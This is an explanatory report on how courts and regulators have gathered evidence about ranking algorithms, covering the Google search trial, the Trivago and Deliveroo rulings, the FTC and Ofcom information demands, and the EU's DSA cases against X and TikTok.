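The way Google collected Bing's results may have added to the problem. Raters saw every page in a mobile format, but about a third of the queries in the comparison had come from desktop computers. According to a 2020 Google document, the two search engines were "comparable" on desktop. Google also had to copy Bing's pages automatically. In one such test, according to another 2020 document, Bing had no information about the user's location, "so Google is much better". Fox replied that Google had fixed its earlier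 problems with copying Bing's pages, but Oard thought others might remain.

These objections to the ratings are reasonable, but on their own they do little to help the government's case. Oard could not say how far the gap was overstated, and he doubted that a correction would halve it. Halving it would leave a gap of 1.96 points and raise Fox's share from 2.9% to 5.8%. Even then, the loss from retraining would have to be nearly nine times what Fox measured for user data to explain half the gap.

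The frozen copy was a more serious limitation. It could not use the last day's clicks, so the experiment could not test how user data helps Google respond to breaking news. The experiment also started with a search engine that engineers had spent years improving with user data. Nayak had testified before trial that his team looked at queries with low scores to work out what Google was missing. A company with fewer users sees fewer of these failures, and may never think of the component that would fix them. Oard said that to measure that effect, "you'd have to replay 20 years of search engine development".

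Discovery had given Oard, the government's expert, a great deal to read, but he could not repeat the experiment he was criticising or run a better version. He had Fox's written description, but not the systems or all the data, and he did not know whether Google had preserved them. He also could not tell from the description how Google had handled the components that place images and other features on the page.

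The court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records some useful concessions that Google's lawyer got from Oard in cross-examination that afternoon. Oard suspected that doubling Bing's data would improve its results substantially, but said he would need an experiment to find out. He agreed that a breakthrough in algorithms could allow a competitor to overtake Google. Google had itself replaced AltaVista, the leading search engine of the 1990s, despite starting with fewer queries. Oard pointed out, however, that search engines then did not use click data as they do now.

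The lawyer also showed him a 2009 Microsoft email reporting that adding training data had produced no additional gains. But the email was 14 years old, and Oard could not tell which system it described.

### How the judge weighed the experts

Mehta called Fox's experiment "an interesting exercise" and gave it little weight. The government had asked him to exclude the experiment as unreliable, but he decided he did not need to because it had not persuaded him. He gave three reasons, and only the last came from Oard.

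His first reason was Google's own behaviour. If the company could match its current quality with Bing's amount of data, Mehta would have expected it to save money and protect users' privacy by keeping less. Google had made no effort to verify the result with further experiments, and key employees had never heard of it. Comparing a study commissioned for a lawsuit with the company's behaviour is a sensible test but an indirect one, because a company will keep an extra month of data as long as it is worth slightly more than it costs to store.

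Mehta then reasoned that even if Fox's figure was correct and more data would add little for Bing, Bing had reached that point only after nearly two decades of operation and a deal that also gave it Yahoo's data. A small company would have no such history, so the contracts could still keep new competitors out.

Finally, he accepted Oard's argument about the years of development behind the frozen system, and quoted the line about replaying 20 years. This argument is the most convincing of the three, because Fox could not have answered it by correcting the ratings or the choice of components. He had tested whether Google's finished search engine still needed so much data, but the government's claim depended partly on whether another company could have built an equally good one without that much data.

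Drawing on testimony and documents from many sources, Mehta found that user data "directly improves quality" at every stage of search. He did not need to decide how much of the gap user data explained, because the legal test he applied required only that the contracts reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly. When he discussed the experiment, he did not rule on Oard's complaints about Glue, mobile ratings or copied pages, or replace 2.9% with a figure of his own.

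### Curves and thresholds

The trial made the names and purposes of many signals public, but Kim's 2025 call shows how much that information leaves out. Engineers make a signal by looking at data, fitting a curve to it and choosing a threshold. Suppose two search engines both reward pages where visitors stay for at least a minute. One starts to raise a page's score when 20% of visitors stay that long, and the other when 60% do. If 40% of a page's visitors stay for a minute, the page would benefit only on the first engine, although a list of signals would look the same for both.

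Kim said that a leak of Google documents, probably the technical files that became public in 2024, had named parts of the ranking system without giving the curves and thresholds. He said the documents were not enough to work these out, but the data probably would be. One of his examples was the box offering help to people who search for information about suicide. Google had worked hard to decide when it should appear, but someone with the logs could see which queries had triggered it and infer the rule without seeing any code.

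Kim had a reason to stress this, because the government was asking the court to make Google share its data, and Google was arguing that competitors would use it to copy its work. That argument is in tension with Google's position at the first trial that click data was overrated, though it doesn't quite contradict it. Nayak said on his call that a few hundred pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate some signals, so a small sample could reveal Google's engineering even if a very large one did little to improve a finished search engine.

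In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its index and user data, including data behind Glue, with qualified competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

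## Courts that examined hotel and courier rankings

Four years before the Google trial, an Australian judge examined the ranking system of Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices. Two computer scientists who had access to the system's code helped the judge come closer to measuring it than Judge Mehta came with Google's. Mehta did not have to decide how much each signal counted in the ranking. In December 2020 a judge in Bologna, Italy, ruled on how the food delivery company Deliveroo ranked its couriers, although the company never explained how it calculated their scores.

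### How Trivago chose its green price

Trivago gathers prices for the same hotel from many booking sites. It showed one offer for each hotel in large green type and put the others in smaller type or behind a "More Deals" button. It advertised on Australian television that it made finding "the ideal hotel for the best price" easy. Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued in August 2018, alleging that Trivago chose the green offer primarily according to how much the booking site would pay.

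Booking sites paid Trivago whenever a user clicked on one of their offers, even if the user booked nothing. Each site bid an amount per click. Judge Mark Moshinsky described what happened next in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020). Trivago multiplied the bid by a "priority modifier", supposedly a quality adjustment, and estimated what it stood to earn from showing the offer:

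expected gain = predicted chance of a click × bid × priority modifier

In an invented example, a site that bid A$1.50, with a modifier of 0.8 and a 5% predicted chance of a click, would have an expected gain of 6 cents. The algorithm filtered out offers whose expected gain was too low or whose bid fell below a minimum that remains confidential. It gave each offer a composite score based mainly on its price and its adjusted bid, and the offer with the highest score took the green position. The algorithm did not use features such as free breakfast or free cancellation.

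An offer with a bid below the minimum did not appear on the site, even if it was the cheapest. Moshinsky held that this alone made it misleading to advertise that Trivago would quickly find the cheapest rate. Trivago had already admitted that those advertisements broke the law, but it contested the claim about the green offers.

### What the experts agreed on

The ACCC called Victor Bajanov, of the data firm Quantium, and Trivago called David Parkes, a Harvard professor. Their material included source code, pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps written for people to read) and written descriptions. They also had data on offers in four Australian capital cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018. Bajanov did not have the algorithm's weights at first, so he estimated them from the data, while Parkes had the actual weights.

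After exchanging reports, the two experts wrote a joint report that answered nine questions about how the algorithm worked, which factors influenced it and how important each was, which offers it filtered out, and how often a more expensive offer ranked above a cheaper one. They then testified together, question by question, in a courtroom closed to protect Trivago's trade secrets. Neither disputed how the other had carried out his main analysis. This gave the judge more reliable evidence than Google's retraining experiment did, which the government's expert could not repeat.

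They agreed that a dearer offer beat a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. Their other figures show how much dearer it was:

| Green offer compared with the cheapest | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% dearer | 29.9% |
| 1–5% dearer | 16.2% |
| 5–10% dearer | 9.4% |
| 10–20% dearer | 8.6% |
| More than 20% dearer | 2.7% |

The 66.8% figure sounds somewhat worse than it was, because almost half of the more expensive offers would have added at most A$2 to the price of a A$200 room. But in about one listing in nine, the difference would have been more than A$20. The 66.8% also counts cheaper offers that Trivago had filtered out, so users could not always have found the better price by looking further down the page.

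Three dates are a small sample of a period that ran from December 2016 to September 2019. Evidence from the later penalty hearing, which the judge describes in *ACCC v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), covers the whole period. Users clicked on green offers about 104 million times, and about 57 million of those clicks (55%) were on offers that were not the cheapest. These figures count clicks rather than listings, but they suggest that the three dates were not unusual.

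### Price or payment

The experts disagreed about how important each factor was in choosing the green offer. These are the ranges they found across the three dates:

| Factor | Bajanov | Parkes |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Price of the offer | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Bajanov trained a gradient boosting model to explain which offers had won. This machine-learning method predicts an outcome and estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction. Parkes did something close to a replay, changing the prices and bids in the recorded listings and working out whether the algorithm would have chosen differently.

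An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose an offer loses one point per dollar of price and gains ten per dollar of bid. One site asks A$200, bids A$1 and scores −190. Another asks A$202, bids A$2 and wins with −182. If most listings look like this, the bids will predict nearly every winner and the prices will seem irrelevant. But if the winner had asked A$250, it would have scored −230 and lost. Booking sites keep their prices close together partly because high prices lower their scores.

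Parkes therefore called the bid a tiebreaker. The judge doubted that the word suited cases where the green offer cost substantially more than the cheapest. He declined to choose between the two methods, since the experts had used them to answer different questions, and relied on the points on which the experts agreed. Even by Parkes's measure, the bid was the second most important factor. Both experts agreed that when a more expensive offer beat the cheapest, a difference in bids explained the result more than any other factor. In 95.9% of those cases, the winner had made the higher bid.

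This is a sensible way to handle the disagreement. Bajanov's figures are more useful for a traveller wondering why a more expensive offer came first, and Parkes's for a booking site deciding whether to cut its price or raise its bid. Neither set supports the simple claim that Trivago sorted hotel offers by payment.

### A better room for the money?

The ACCC argued that the green type implied an offer was either the cheapest or more attractive in some other way. Trivago could therefore still have defended showing more expensive offers in green if they were better.

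Parkes looked for evidence of this on the live site in July and August 2019. He took 85 listings in which the green offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one shown, and compared the two offers on five features, including free cancellation, breakfast and bed size. The offers differed in 87% of the listings, and the statistically significant differences favoured the green offer. Since the algorithm ignored these features, he inferred that the bids carried information about them. A booking site with a more attractive offer can expect more of its visitors to book, so it can afford to pay more for each click.

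Moshinsky rejected the inference because there was no evidence of how booking sites decided their bids. A site might also bid more because it earns a larger commission. Parkes also had not put a value on the features, so he could not show that a free breakfast was worth the extra price. His theory is plausible as a tendency, but it falls well short of showing that the more expensive offers were generally better deals.

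Trivago called no officer or employee to explain the system, which hurt its case on the priority modifier. The modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score". Trivago had told booking sites and the ACCC that this score measured how good a site's web page was for users. Parkes acknowledged that he relied on those statements to understand the score, and that neither expert had been able to analyse how Trivago calculated it. The judge refused to assume that the score worked as described, and said that even if it did, it measured the quality of a web page rather than of a hotel room.

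### The appeal and the penalty

Trivago argued on appeal that Bajanov's model was irrelevant because it examined the algorithm's results rather than the algorithm. It also argued that the ACCC had failed to prove that payment was the primary factor. Three Federal Court of Australia judges dismissed the appeal in November 2020 in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). They saw no good reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm worked from its results. The ACCC had also alleged that the algorithm gave bids "a significant weighting", and the evidence proved that. The trial judge's formal declarations left out the claim that payment was the primary factor, so that claim never became a finding.

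The appeal judges described the algorithm's operation as "peculiarly within the knowledge of Trivago", but said the burden of proof had stayed with the ACCC. Trivago's decision not to call employees as witnesses left the company's explanation unsupported.

On 22 April 2022 Moshinsky ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. According to the ACCC, Trivago admitted that users had overpaid by about A$38 million. The New Daily (2022) reported that the judge estimated the loss to consumers to be "in the order of $30 million" and found that the conduct was intentional.

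### Deliveroo's Monday queue

Three Bologna unions sued Deliveroo's Italian company in December 2019 over how couriers booked shifts. Every Monday, Deliveroo opened the next week's calendar to couriers in three groups, and each group could take only the shifts left by earlier groups. Judge Chiara Zompì describes the system in the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza*. The percentages below come from Deliveroo's witness, Martino Madelli, and the hours from Antonio Prisco, a courier who testified for the unions and had been in all three groups.

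| Calendar opened | Couriers admitted | Hours Prisco said one could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Top 15% by score | As many as 40 |
| 15:00 | Next 25% | 13–17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | 1–2 |

Two scores, reliability and participation, determined a courier's group. The reliability score fell when a courier booked a shift but did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. Couriers could log in only from inside the delivery zone, and the app checked their location. The participation score depended on how often a courier was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

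A courier who stayed at home on strike would therefore score lower on reliability, and perhaps on participation. Deliveroo replied that a striker could log in and refuse every order. Zompì answered that this would mean turning up at the workplace, which is incompatible with a strike. Cancelling well in advance would not help either, because Deliveroo could then find a replacement and the strike would have no effect.

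### Ruling without the formula

The unions said that cancelling a shift less than 24 hours before it began lowered a courier's score, and Deliveroo said it made no difference. Deliveroo never explained the actual calculation to the court, and Zompì wrote that this ruled out a closer examination. She held that the company had the burden of proving how the calculation worked, under a general principle that the party closest to the evidence should supply it.

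Zompì found the evidence proved that late cancellation could harm a courier's scores, at least for participation. Deliveroo warned couriers on its own website that a day with a late cancellation would count among the 14 days used to calculate their scores, and could lower those scores. Prisco testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. Madelli first said that the timing of a cancellation made no difference to the scores, then conceded that a late one could occasionally affect participation. That could happen if a cancelled Saturday counted as one of the 14 days but added no peak hours.

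Zompì found discrimination because Deliveroo treated a courier who missed a shift or cancelled late on a whim the same as one who was on strike, ill or caring for a sick child. Under Italian law, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the protection of personal beliefs covers union activity. Deliveroo said it neither knew nor wanted to know couriers' reasons. But Madelli testified that staff could correct a courier's scores in two situations: after an accident that affected consecutive shifts, or when the system crashed. Zompì concluded that Deliveroo could take reasons into account and had chosen not to in other cases.

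The rules on proof also helped the unions, because claimants in Italian discrimination cases need only establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the defendant must then disprove it. Deliveroo also had to show that its rule was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Its argument that couriers were self-employed did not persuade the judge.

The unions did not have to identify any courier who had lost work by striking, and Zompì described the disadvantage as potential. A union official testified that couriers were reluctant to strike because of their scores, which is some evidence of an effect but does not measure it. The size of the penalty is hard to work out even in principle, because the groups were percentages of all couriers and a missed shift mattered only if it moved someone below others. If every courier missed one shift in the same strike,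 their order might barely change, but if only a few went on strike, those few could fall a long way.

Deliveroo had told the court that it scrapped the tiered system on 2 November 2020 and asked it to end the case. Zompì refused because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages. The law journal article *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) describes her ruling as probably the first in Europe on algorithmic discrimination.

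Zompì's reasoning concerns the courier scores and the booking calendar. Deliveroo told the court that its "Frank" algorithm assigned orders to couriers and had nothing to do with their scores. Some commentary mistakenly blames Frank. A university summary, IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), calls it a discriminatory algorithm, and Fernandez Sanchez (2021) names it in the title *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*.

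### When a known rule is enough

Zompì could rule without the formula because the unions objected to a rule that Deliveroo had largely disclosed, which lowered a courier's score for missing a booked shift, whatever the reason. The same approach can work when a company refuses to hand over source code, if the objectionable rule is visible some other way. It would have been much less useful against Trivago. The minimum bid showed that some cheap offers could disappear, but only data could show how often a more expensive offer beat a cheaper one and how much more it cost.

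Data without the algorithm could also have misled the Australian court. SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020), a lawyer's commentary, argues that the judge relied mainly on the results of running the algorithm rather than on an examination of how it worked. That is broadly true of the 66.8% figure. But Parkes's 85 pairs, taken alone, might have suggested that Trivago favoured offers with free cancellation or breakfast. The experts could rule that out because they knew the algorithm's inputs.

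The missing formula would matter more if someone had to check a repaired version of Deliveroo's system. Even if the company stopped lowering a courier's reliability score for striking, a strike on a Saturday night could still lower the courier's participation score. To find out whether it did, an inspector would need the formula or enough couriers' records to reconstruct it.

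## Regulators' demands for information

An inspector checking a repaired version of Deliveroo's ranking would need its formula or its couriers' records. Regulators can often order a company to hand over both before anyone sues, and they can ask again if an answer looks wrong. This table starts with powers that leave the company to prepare most of the evidence and ends with those that let officials collect it themselves.

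| Power | What the regulator receives | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Descriptions and figures written for the regulator | The wording and the calculations |
| Document orders | Files that staff wrote for their own use | The search for relevant files |
| Data analysis | Large sets of raw records | Which events it recorded in the first place |
| Inspection | Databases, documents and explanations from staff | What it kept before the visit |
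| Supervised access | The running system and the results of tests on it | How closely the test version matches the one users get |

### Nine companies' combined answers

On 14 December 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, sent identical orders to nine companies: Amazon, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube. The FTC asked, among other things, how each company used algorithms to measure and promote engagement, and how it tested them. It sent the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It has since used the same power to question companies that offer companion chatbots.

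The FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024) summarised the answers almost four years later. Most of the companies described ranking items by predicted interest or engagement, which is similar to how Meta and X publicly describe their own ranking. The inputs sometimes included an age or gender that the company had inferred. Several companies acknowledged that engagement and past activity often carried the most weight. A few services also counted "quality", but FTC staff could not tell how much it mattered or how the services defined it.

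Several companies confirmed, in response to a legal order, that engagement often carries the most weight in their algorithms. This is useful evidence, but nobody tested the companies' statements in cross-examination.

Some companies did not identify their most important factors, or said they could not because their models were complex and kept changing. This explanation may be partly true, since a large model does not necessarily have one fixed weight for each input. But a company can remove an input, run the model again and measure how much the ranking changes, much as Google did in its retraining experiment.

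The FTC Act forbids the agency from disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so staff combined the answers and replaced the companies' names with phrases such as "some Companies" and "at least one". Readers cannot tell whether TikTok was among those that gave engagement the most weight, or compare Snap's answer with what Snap has said elsewhere. A company can occasionally be identified anyway. For example, staff wrote that at least one service had let users switch to a chronological feed, and the footnote cites a news article about Twitter.

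The FTC's orders covered 2019 and 2020. During that period, Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction to zero, according to files copied by Facebook employee Frances Haugen. The FTC's account contains nothing nearly as specific. Facebook may have given the agency more detail in private, and the FTC can still consult the individual answers, but the public learned much more about Facebook's weights from Haugen's files than from the FTC's study.

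Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, complained in the preface that many answers were limited, incomplete or unhelpful. He thought the companies had crafted them to avoid revealing key information. When staff asked for a full list of the data each company collected, they often met "stonewalling, foot-dragging, and partial responses". Levine wrote that the FTC got enough information to finish the study because it could threaten to take the companies to court.

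Some answers were hard to believe. Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner, pointed out that companies said their algorithms could detect a user aged 13 or 14 but not one under 13. This could be literally true if a company's model had no category for younger children. American privacy law imposes extra duties on companies that know they have users under 13, which gives them a reason not to look for those users.

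### TikTok's wrong figures

Even a simple written answer to a regulator can be wrong. On 6 July 2023 Ofcom ordered TikTok to provide information about its parental controls for a report on how video platforms protect children. TikTok reported in September how many people used the controls, then told Ofcom in December that the data was inaccurate, according to LBC's *TikTok fined £1.8m over failure to provide accurate information to Ofcom* (2024).

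Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024 for giving inaccurate information in response to a statutory request (Ofcom, *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request*, 2023). TikTok accepted the finding and fully admitted liability, so Ofcom reduced the fine by 25% from £2.5 million.

By then the error had forced Ofcom to remove details about the effectiveness of the controls from its report, according to Neowin's *UK regulator fines TikTok almost £2 million for providing incorrect information*. TikTok sent accurate but partial figures on 28 March 2024, nearly nine months after the original order.

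Ofcom said the fine would have been significantly higher if TikTok had not reported the problem itself. This policy is sensible, because a company that expected no credit for reporting its mistakes might keep quiet. But nothing in Ofcom's published summary suggests that its staff had spotted the error themselves. Ofcom's question was also fairly easy to answer, since TikTok only had to count accounts using a particular feature. A regulator would find it much harder to notice a mistake in a description of how a feed weighs watch time against likes.

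### Orders to X and TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the European Commission all the powers in the table over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can send questions and fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for an incorrect or misleading answer. It can interview people who agree to talk, inspect premises, and order a company to keep documents, give access to its databases and algorithms, and explain how they work. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act's main rules.

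The European Commission usually starts by requesting information from a company. Its public case log shows that it sent requests to the shopping site AliExpress in November 2023 and January 2024, then opened formal proceedings that March. The next public step is often a preliminary finding, in which the Commission sets out its case. The company can then examine the evidence and reply. Officials have seen the company's records by this stage, so their case is better supported than the complaint that begins a lawsuit, but it is still an allegation.

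The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under digital services act* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and to keep documents about any later changes until the end of the year. As part of the same inquiry into the system, the Commission also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, the interfaces through which other software retrieves data from the platform. The order to keep documents was a useful precaution because platforms often change their ranking.

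These demands do not appear to have led to any published finding about X's ranking, even a preliminary one. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA, but the fine was for breaches of transparency duties, such as misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan, which covers transparency and researchers' access to data (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*).

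X had meanwhile announced that it was switching to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model that also powers its chatbot. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation to cover the new recommender and opened a separate one into Grok's other functions on X, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Grok investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) urged the Commission to enforce the law.

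The DSA also requires large platforms to assess their own risks every year, and regulators can read these assessments before deciding what to ask. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites an estimate that users later got Grok to make at least 23,000 such images. Officials who relied on those reports to choose their questions would have had no reason to ask about Grok.

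The European Commission's case against TikTok has gone further. The Commission opened it on 19 February 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA*. Two years later it made a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), officials had examined TikTok's internal data and documents, read its answers to their questions and interviewed experts. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

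In July, the Commission added a preliminary finding about teenagers' accounts. According to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection commissioner (IDPC), TikTok lets minors make their accounts public, and the For You feed can then recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

A third preliminary finding, in November, dealt most directly with ranking. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the algorithm treats repeated watching and liking as "positive signs of interest". TikTok disputes this finding too.

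| Date | Company | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Decision and fine; action plan accepted |
| January 2026 | X | Grok-based recommender | Under investigation |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, including the recommender | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary finding |
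| November 2026 | TikTok | Rabbit holes in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |

The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk posed by rabbit holes. Unlike a plaintiff such as Kaley G.M., it does not have to prove that the feed made a particular teenager ill, and a final decision against TikTok would not establish that.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, which shows the weaknesses in the company's assessment. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing a series of similar videos that are acceptable one at a time but could do harm when repeated. The report gives no limit on how much repetition the models allow. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium", citing among its evidence the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges.

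As Isola points out, those removals do not test dispersion, which works on videos that TikTok permits. If dispersion cut the number of loneliness videos in a teenager's next 100 from 40 to 10, the number of removed videos would be the same as if dispersion had done nothing. TikTok could have counted the loneliness videos in its logs, but it either did not or left the result out of its report.

### 1.7 billion searches

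The European Commission had to count what people saw in its earlier case against Google's shopping service, which compares prices across online shops. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring the service over rival comparison sites. Google put its own service at or near the top of the results and exempted it from the algorithms that ranked rival services. At least two of those algorithms, first applied in 2004 and 2011, tended to demote rivals, according to a Commission fact sheet carried by EUbusiness.

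The evidence included data from about 1.7 billion search queries, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. IBTimes UK's *Google hit with record $2.7 billion fine over shopping search monopoly* puts the search results at 5.2 terabytes. If both figures describe the same material, that is about 3 kilobytes per query, which is enough to store a list of links and their positions but probably not whole pages.

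The European Commission announced that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four of the search results. A rival with that average may have been on page one for some searches, but few people reach page four. The Commission said that the top result received about 35% of clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on page two received about 1%.

Some of that difference would exist even if Google ranked perfectly, because the top result is often the most useful. The Commission therefore also cited evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The page was the same in both positions, so relevance could not explain the fall.

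9to5Google reported that traffic to Google's shopping service grew by as much as 45-fold, while traffic to some rivals fell by up to 92%. The fall is better evidence of harm to rivals, because growth in online shopping could partly explain Google's gain but would have helped its rivals too. Both figures are maximums, so the typical change was smaller.

The Commission objected to Google sparing its own service from demotion, not to demotion as such. To establish this, it had to know which algorithms Google applied to its own service and which to rivals. Search data could show that rivals ranked badly, but it would not have settled the case alone, because Google might have answered that their sites were poor.

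The EU's Court of Justice upheld the Google Shopping fine on 10 September 2024, ending the appeals, according to *Google fined €2.42B for favouring its own shopping service*. The finding against Google is therefore one of the most firmly established about any ranking system. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google another €460 million, under the newer Digital Markets Act, for favouring its own services in search. The decision covers nine services, according to PPC Land. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reported that the Commission also ordered Google to change how it ranks rivals.

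### Inspections at Glovo

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected a courier ranking system similar to Deliveroo's. Foodinho, the Italian company in the Glovo delivery group, used a formula that penalised couriers who rejected orders or were slow to accept them, and gave priority to those who accepted on time or delivered the most. The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, according to its account of the decision, carried by the privacy news site PogoWasRight. In setting the fine, the authority considered Foodinho's poor cooperation and the number of couriers affected, about 19,000.

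The Garante concluded that Foodinho had neither properly explained how its system assigned orders nor ensured that its performance ratings were accurate, according to JD Supra. Couriers had no adequate way to challenge an automated decision. Data protection law let the Garante ask Foodinho directly how its ratings worked and treat an inadequate explanation as a breach in itself, whereas Judge Zompì had to infer part of how Deliveroo scored couriers.

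Italy's data protection authority investigated Foodinho again after a courier died while making a delivery. Its decision (Garante Privacy, 2024) lists visits by a specialist unit of the financial police on 13 and 14 December 2022, 28 February 2023 and 1 March 2023. The officers could demand information and documents and search databases. They returned on 26 and 27 July 2023 after the authority received a report about how the Glovo Couriers app handled couriers' data.

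In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. According to Eurofound (2024), the company had continued several practices similar to those that led to the first fine, such as sending standard messages to couriers whose accounts it had deactivated or blocked. The authority discovered this by checking on the company again.

Foodinho chose not to contest the order and paid a reduced fine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The company asked for more time because the changes were technically complex, and the Garante gave it another 90 days. A company may accept a reduced fine without agreeing with every finding, but findings drawn from its own databases are harder to dismiss than claims by a rival or a union. The published summaries include no estimate of how much work or money couriers lost because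 of their ratings.

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argues in *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* that other countries where Glovo operates can use the decision without repeating the investigation. That would save a lot of time where the software is the same. A Spanish or Polish authority would still need to check that Glovo used the same ratings and settings there, since a company can easily change a threshold for one country.

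### Testing a running system

An inspection shows how a system behaves on particular days. Regulators would learn more about why it behaves that way by watching it run, or by changing an input and observing the result. Britain's Online Safety Act is more specific than the DSA about what this could involve. It lets Ofcom remotely watch a service's algorithms operate in real time, and require a company to carry out a test.

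No regulator appears to have published the results of a test that changes the ranking on a live feed. The closest public example is the European Commission's demand for access to X's APIs, which would let officials follow how posts spread but not change the ranking.

A test could answer the question that TikTok's risk report left open. Inspectors could create 200 accounts with a stated age of 14, have half of them watch every video about loneliness to the end while the rest swipe past, and count the loneliness videos among the next 100 that each account received. To use invented numbers, if the average was 30 for the first group and 5 for the second, watching would account for the extra 25. TikTok could then repeat the test with its dispersion safeguard switched off. If the first group's average rose to 45, dispersion would be preventing 15 such videos in every 100. Test accounts do not behave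 quite like teenagers, but the comparison would measure the safeguard's effect.

Regulators can also check a written answer without access to the live system. Suppose a company states that its feed never shows a teenager more than three videos in a row about weight loss. The regulator could choose 300 sessions at random and demand their logs. If one session in 100 broke the rule, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that did. The regulator has to choose the sessions, because the company could otherwise pick ones that followed the rule. The check would still depend on the company's logs being complete.

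Outside evidence can help a regulator check the company's answers. Users could download their own data or record their screens, and the regulator could look for videos missing from the company's logs. It could also compare an answer with internal documents written before the investigation began, when staff had no reason to tailor them to the regulator. Bedoya's objection about children's ages took even less effort, since he only had to notice that two parts of an answer made little sense together.

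### Delay and secrecy

These investigations are slow. The Google Shopping case took nearly eight years to reach a decision and almost 15 to reach a final ruling, counting from the November 2009 complaint by Foundem, a British price-comparison company. The second Foodinho case took 23 months from the first visit to the decision. The FTC published its findings three years and nine months after sending its orders, although written questions are supposed to be quicker. Twitter had been sold and renamed by then.

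A regulator must also know what to ask, whereas some newer laws require AI developers to report serious incidents without waiting for a question.

Secrecy limits what others can learn from companies' answers to regulators. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission presumes that it should not disclose the evidence it collects under the DSA. It had not published its decision against X when the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released the document in January 2026. Confidentiality has advantages, because companies may hand over more information if rivals cannot read it, and publishing exact thresholds would help spammers. But it also prevents academics from checking the Commission's analysis of TikTok's data, and lawyers for an injured teenager may have to obtain the same records again.

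Companies can object that a demand exposes trade secrets or that officials have misunderstood the product, and American companies also have political support. Before the July 2026 fine on Google, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had warned the EU to stop penalising American technology companies, according to Axios. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA. Neither account shows that the pressure has changed a decision, but the pressure gives the Commission a reason to spend longer checking its evidence before it publishes a finding.

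A platform can change its ranking system during an investigation. When X announced its Grok-based recommender, the Commission's case was already two years old, and the documents the Commission had demanded in January 2025 described the system X was about to replace.

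## Why the evidence is often out of reach

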